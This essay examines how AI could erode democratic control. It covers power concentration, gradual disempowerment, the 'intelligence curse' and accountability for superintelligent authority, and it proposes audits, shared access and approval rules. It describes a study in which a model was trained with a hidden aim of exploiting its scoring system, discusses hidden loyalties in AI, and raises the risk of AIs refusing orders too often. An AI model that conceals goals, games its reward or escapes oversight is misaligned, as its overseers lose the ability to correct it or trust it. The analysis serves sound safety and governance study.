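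Soldiers may be the hardest people for AI to replace. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely see even an attempt, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to be. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, treats control of an automated army as the most speculative danger it covers. Such an army would still need people to supply, maintain and organise it, and they could refuse.

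### Elections that continue but decide little

Power could also concentrate while every election takes place on time. Hadshar makes this case in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, written for a group that advises people on careers. It also starts from the effects of automation:

1. AI could make a few companies or officials far richer and more capable than everyone else, while most people's work loses its value.
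2. Rapid change, lobbying and biased information could stop voters from understanding important decisions in time to influence them.
3. Elections and governments could carry on regardless.

An American who elected a representative in November 2026 can't replace her until November 2028. If AI changes the economy every few months, executives and officials may make many decisions in between. Voters would then keep their formal rights but lose their say over the decisions that matter most.

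Hadshar imagines a United States that still holds elections, but where a council of officials and AI executives runs a national AI project. By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president proposes to block a merger between two of them, but gives up when the council's economic models, built by one of the merging companies, predict disaster. Jackson and Woolley (2025) similarly warn in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* that concentrated wealth and power could leave only a façade of democracy.

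One reply is that voters would still have the legal power to tax AI companies, regulate them or break them up. 80,000 Hours concedes that voters, civil society and the media will try hard to keep their power if they can tell what is happening. Recent events support this. In the 2026 midterms, the AI industry's money did not protect it from a public backlash. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how AI taxes have moved from theory into discussions among federal lawmakers, state governments and company leaders.

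People also control things that AI companies need. As The Korea Times' *The AI curse* (2026) points out, a data centre requires land, water, electricity and local permission. This power may not last, because residents have more influence over a data centre before it opens than afterwards.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that countries with free and fair elections already tolerate great inequalities of wealth and influence, so voters who have the right to tax the rich may not use it. But Enns found that public opinion and business groups both influenced US policy, so existing inequality hasn't made voters powerless.

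A tax also has to apply to the income it is meant to capture. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a British economy in which AI and robots do most of the work. In this model, an ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing because companies deduct the licence fees they pay for AI and competition removes most of their remaining profit.

Suppose a British company earns £100 million and pays £90 million of it to an American AI company. A 25% tax on the remaining £10 million raises £2.5 million, while a 10% levy on the payment to the AI company would raise £9 million. British voters could demand such a levy, but the American government might retaliate. American voters are in a stronger position because the leading AI companies are subject to American law.

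### Institutions that stop depending on people

Nobody has to want power for people to lose it, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work.
2. AI will replace much of that work because it will be cheaper or better.
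3. As this happens, the systems will have less reason to serve people, and people will have fewer ways to correct them.
4. A loss of influence in one system will spread to the others.

If machines replace human workers, people could eventually lose their influence over society permanently. A city that needs nurses and bus drivers has a reason to keep rents affordable for them, even if none of them ever attends a council meeting. If machines do their jobs, the city loses that reason, even though the nurses and drivers can still vote.

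People might not notice at first that they are losing power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" disempowerment, in which people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute" disempowerment, people can no longer get even basic necessities, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution can make up for another's failure. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes. Competition helps against a coup but makes this problem worse, because a company or country that keeps people in charge out of principle may lose to one that doesn't.

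So far, people's work remains essential. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of US output has been around 60% for more than a century. A narrower measure that excludes the self-employed has fallen to a record low. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter. AI may have contributed to the fall, but the cause can't be determined from this figure, and employees still receive nearly half of national income.

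Wages might not collapse even if AI takes over much of the work. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can keep rising if automation is slow enough or if some tasks remain too complex for AI. Wages collapse in the model only if machines can do everything people can.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because inventing a method, turning it into a product and reorganising work around it all take time. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, for example, still has to train its staff, rewrite its procedures and satisfy its insurers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and to spend more of their working time supervising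 AI.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the argument that AI causes benefits and harms when people use it, not when a company develops it, so institutions have many opportunities to intervene. It says this would hold even if AI could improve itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is strongest for hospitals, schools and courts, where mistakes are costly and many people have to agree to a change. It is weaker for police forces and AI companies, the organisations that matter most for a seizure of power. Chinese police bought more facial-recognition AI within three months of local unrest, and AI companies already use their own models for much of their research. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, so their reply will persuade few people who expect it soon. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that adoption is slow where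 safety is critical but argues that the two understate how much AI will change.

People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include every process that makes matters worse and hardly any that would slow the decline. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička notes that today's threatened workers are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union's welfare systems and labour laws softening the shock more than American ones.

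Resistance may not succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Jedlička thinks that people whose jobs depend on AI could become a powerful group defending it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to use AI to predict and stop unrest, and the evidence that facial recognition reduced protest in China gives some support to this view. Strikes also become less effective once employers can do without the strikers. The public therefore has the most bargaining power before automation is complete, when the danger is also easiest to dismiss.

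### The comparison with oil money

Some governments already get most of their money without needing their people's work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, use these oil-rich and mineral-rich countries to predict what AI could do:

1. Governments and companies invest in people mainly because people produce taxes and profits or can threaten their hold on power.
2. Governments that live off natural resources have less reason to invest in people, and many neglect them.
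3. AI could provide most public revenue and company profit without human workers.

Powerful actors would then have no reason to pay for schools, wages and welfare, and ordinary people would lose their bargaining power. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than in oil states, because those states still need some workers, soldiers and officials, and their oil will eventually run out.

*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. By this measure, most rich countries are still far from depending on AI companies.

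Governments with similar oil revenue can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. But Oman's people were treated well without having democratic control, since they couldn't vote out their sultan.

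Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported in 2011, using data since 1800, that countries did not become more authoritarian as they grew more reliant on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries and kept far more of the profit. If Andersen and Ross are right, heavy taxes on AI could limit the power of companies but also give governments the kind of income that Drago and Laine fear.

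The strongest reply is based on countries that were already democratic when they found oil. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway put its oil money into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine answer that Norway already had a stable democracy, an effective civil service and little corruption, and that few countries have these advantages.

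Norway's success is encouraging for established democracies, but it is only a partial guide to the effects of AI. Its government gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and oil did not make Norwegian workers, soldiers or officials unnecessary. A country where AI made all three groups unnecessary would have lost the protections that Norway kept.

Competition is a weak reply to Drago and Laine's argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect several AI powers, partly because robots will take time to build, but ten companies that don't need workers have no more reason to pay them than one does. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, concludes that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to serve citizens.

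### Which premises rest on present evidence

The four arguments combine observations about today's world with predictions about AI that doesn't exist yet.

| Premise | Present evidence | What depends on future AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers need many people's cooperation | Strong, from the history of governments and coups | AI that can replace most soldiers and officials |
| A few people can keep the best AI for themselves | Companies already have stronger unreleased models | A lead large enough to overpower everyone else |
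| AI can have hidden loyalties | Researchers have built test models with hidden aims | Loyalties that survive thorough audits |
| Elections can continue but lose their effect | Money influences policy, but voters still remove governments | Change too fast for elections and laws to follow |
| Institutions serve people because they need them | Plausible, but hard to separate from voting and culture | AI that does nearly all valuable work |
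| Revenue that doesn't come from citizens weakens democracy | Disputed, and weaker for established democracies | AI companies that pay most of a government's revenue |

The least certain premises are about how completely AI will replace people. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The two questions seem nearly identical, so the 69-year gap suggests the answers depend heavily on wording. The researchers also answered before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

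Some of the capabilities that worried Forethought in 2025 have since arrived, at least in part. Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Democratic control could also weaken well before AI replaces everyone. A government that can do without a tenth of its police officers still needs public cooperation, but it has fewer people who might refuse an order.

### When limits on companies strengthen the state

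Most ways of restraining AI companies give more power to government officials. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that closer oversight of companies could make it harder for an executive to seize power and easier for an official to do so. A single national AI project could end dangerous races between companies, but it would carry the same risk because whoever ran it would have no domestic rival.

Kapoor and Narayanan develop this objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They discuss restricting what companies may release in order to keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and rivals can catch up within months. To maintain the restrictions, a government would have to license new models, limit open-weight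 ones and perhaps control where researchers may travel. New technologies would then bring demands for more such powers.

They point to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s. The government argued that criminals would use encryption software, imposed export controls on it and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Narayanan warns in slides for a World Bank event that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power.

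Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find their own software flaws. This requires no new power over what people may publish. But it mainly defends against criminals and foreign attackers, and wouldn't stop a president who ignores the courts. They also admit that the US government is bad at the patient, cooperative policymaking that resilience needs.

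The objection is a good reason to divide power over AI among several parts of the state. If an agency can inspect an AI company's strongest models, the law can require the agency to report to Congress as well as the president. If the agency can block a model, a court can review the decision before or after it takes effect. A short emergency order that expires unless a judge extends it would let officials act quickly without giving them a permanent power.

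### Holding to account what people can't understand

People already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Most borrowers don't understand a central bank's economic models, but they notice inflation, and legislators can hire economists to question the bank and can change its powers. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that such arrangements work only because experts and the people who rely on them have roughly comparable minds.

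To test this idea, Rost imagined a superintelligent AI with authority over a limited set of problems. The paper checks it against six conditions that people usually expect unelected bodies to meet:

- Legitimacy, meaning a right to govern that citizens can accept
- Accountability for its actions
- The possibility of correcting it or shutting it down
- Freedom for citizens from arbitrary power
- A limited scope
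- The ability to cope with stress and failure

The imagined AI failed four of them for reasons built into the arrangement. Rost thinks better institutional design could deal with two of the failures, scope and coping with stress. The failures of legitimacy and of freedom from arbitrary power are harder to fix. Citizens can't judge reasons they can't follow. And if they can't effectively challenge an authority, it has arbitrary power over them even if it treats them well. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination. A tenant whose kind landlord could evict her at any moment is in a similar position.

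Rost also found that safeguards that normally work separately began to fail together, because they all rely on people being able to oversee the AI. If auditors can't explain a decision, a judge has little to review, and voters won't know that anything went wrong. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists authority that nobody can audit as one of seven threats to democracy.

This analysis is of an imaginary system, so it can't show how large a gap in ability people could manage. In some fields, people can check a result without understanding how anyone reached it. A computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof, and people can see within days whether a storm forecast was right. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study likewise became much better at judging an AI assistant once they learned the correct answers.

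People can hold AI to account more easily for narrow tasks with quick, visible results than for political decisions, which are harder to check. No computer can verify that a rent law is fair, for example, because people disagree about what fairness means. The law's effects may also take years to appear, and nobody can see what would have happened under a different law.

AI leaders argued over a similar distinction in November 2026. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic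 said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours giving up human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. Altman and Wang work for Anthropic's competitors, so they had a commercial reason to take the popular side.

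Amodei's distinction is useful, but the boundary can move. A passenger chooses where a self-driving car goes and can see whether it gets there. A city might let AI control its traffic lights, then set road charges, then decide which neighbourhoods get new roads. The last step is a political decision, even though each step looks like only a slightly larger task than the one before. Rost expects constant pressure to expand the authority of an AI that does everything better than people. A council could resist that pressure by requiring a public vote for each expansion and keeping enough trained staff to take the work back.

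### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Auditors could look for hidden loyalties before anyone uses an AI system in government. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's inner workings and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

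The experiment supports Forethought's recommendation that auditors get full access, including to training data and code. But a company with much better AI than its auditors might hide a loyalty more skilfully than these researchers did. Several auditors would help if they worked in different ways. If each has a 70% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, three independent auditors would all miss it about 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), but three who used the same AI tool might all miss it 30% of the time. Evaluators would give little protection if they certified themselves and competed on price, as critics feared would happen under Anthropic's draft bill.

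Sharing access to the strongest models would make it harder for one group to get far ahead. Forethought suggests giving the public access to general abilities such as planning and analysis. If that is too dangerous, legislators, auditors and several parts of the government could still have access. Wider access to the most dangerous skills, such as weapons design, would help terrorists as well as people defending democracy. Those who get access also need enough computing power and staff to use it, because a legislature that can put only ten questions a day to a model could not keep up with a president who can run a million copies.

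Sharing a single model would also spread any hidden loyalty it had. Forethought wants militaries to make such a loyalty less dangerous by using AI from several independent companies, although this costs more and the systems might not work well together.

AI systems could also put the law above the orders of any leader. A soldier may refuse an illegal order, and Forethought wants the AI that replaces him to do the same. This rule is hard to apply because the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis, and an AI may not know enough to tell whether an order is legal. If it refuses too often, commanders will demand a more obedient one. If it accepts the leader's interpretation whenever there is doubt, it offers little protection when people need it most. One solution would be for the AI to follow court rulings and delay drastic actions until a court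 can rule, but a leader who controlled the courts or could change the law would still get his way.

Requiring several people to approve important orders could replace some of the refusals that automation removes, but only if those people are independent. In the earlier example, five officials who each had a 5% chance of refusing would let an unlawful order through 77% of the time. If each had a 50% chance of refusing, because they came from different parties and the leader couldn't dismiss them, the order would get through only 3% of the time.

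Forethought expects these safeguards to reduce the danger considerably, even though a determined leader might remove them all. It reasons that removing some would require other people's agreement, and that many leaders might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Powerful people also have a reason to support the safeguards, since most would lose if someone else took over. That reason is strongest now, while nobody knows who would win.

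None of this would stop the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could happen even if every AI system obeyed the law and had no hidden loyalties. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it. As a start, they suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue progressively. Measurement is the easiest to begin, and it would give voters some warning while governments still depend on their work and taxes.
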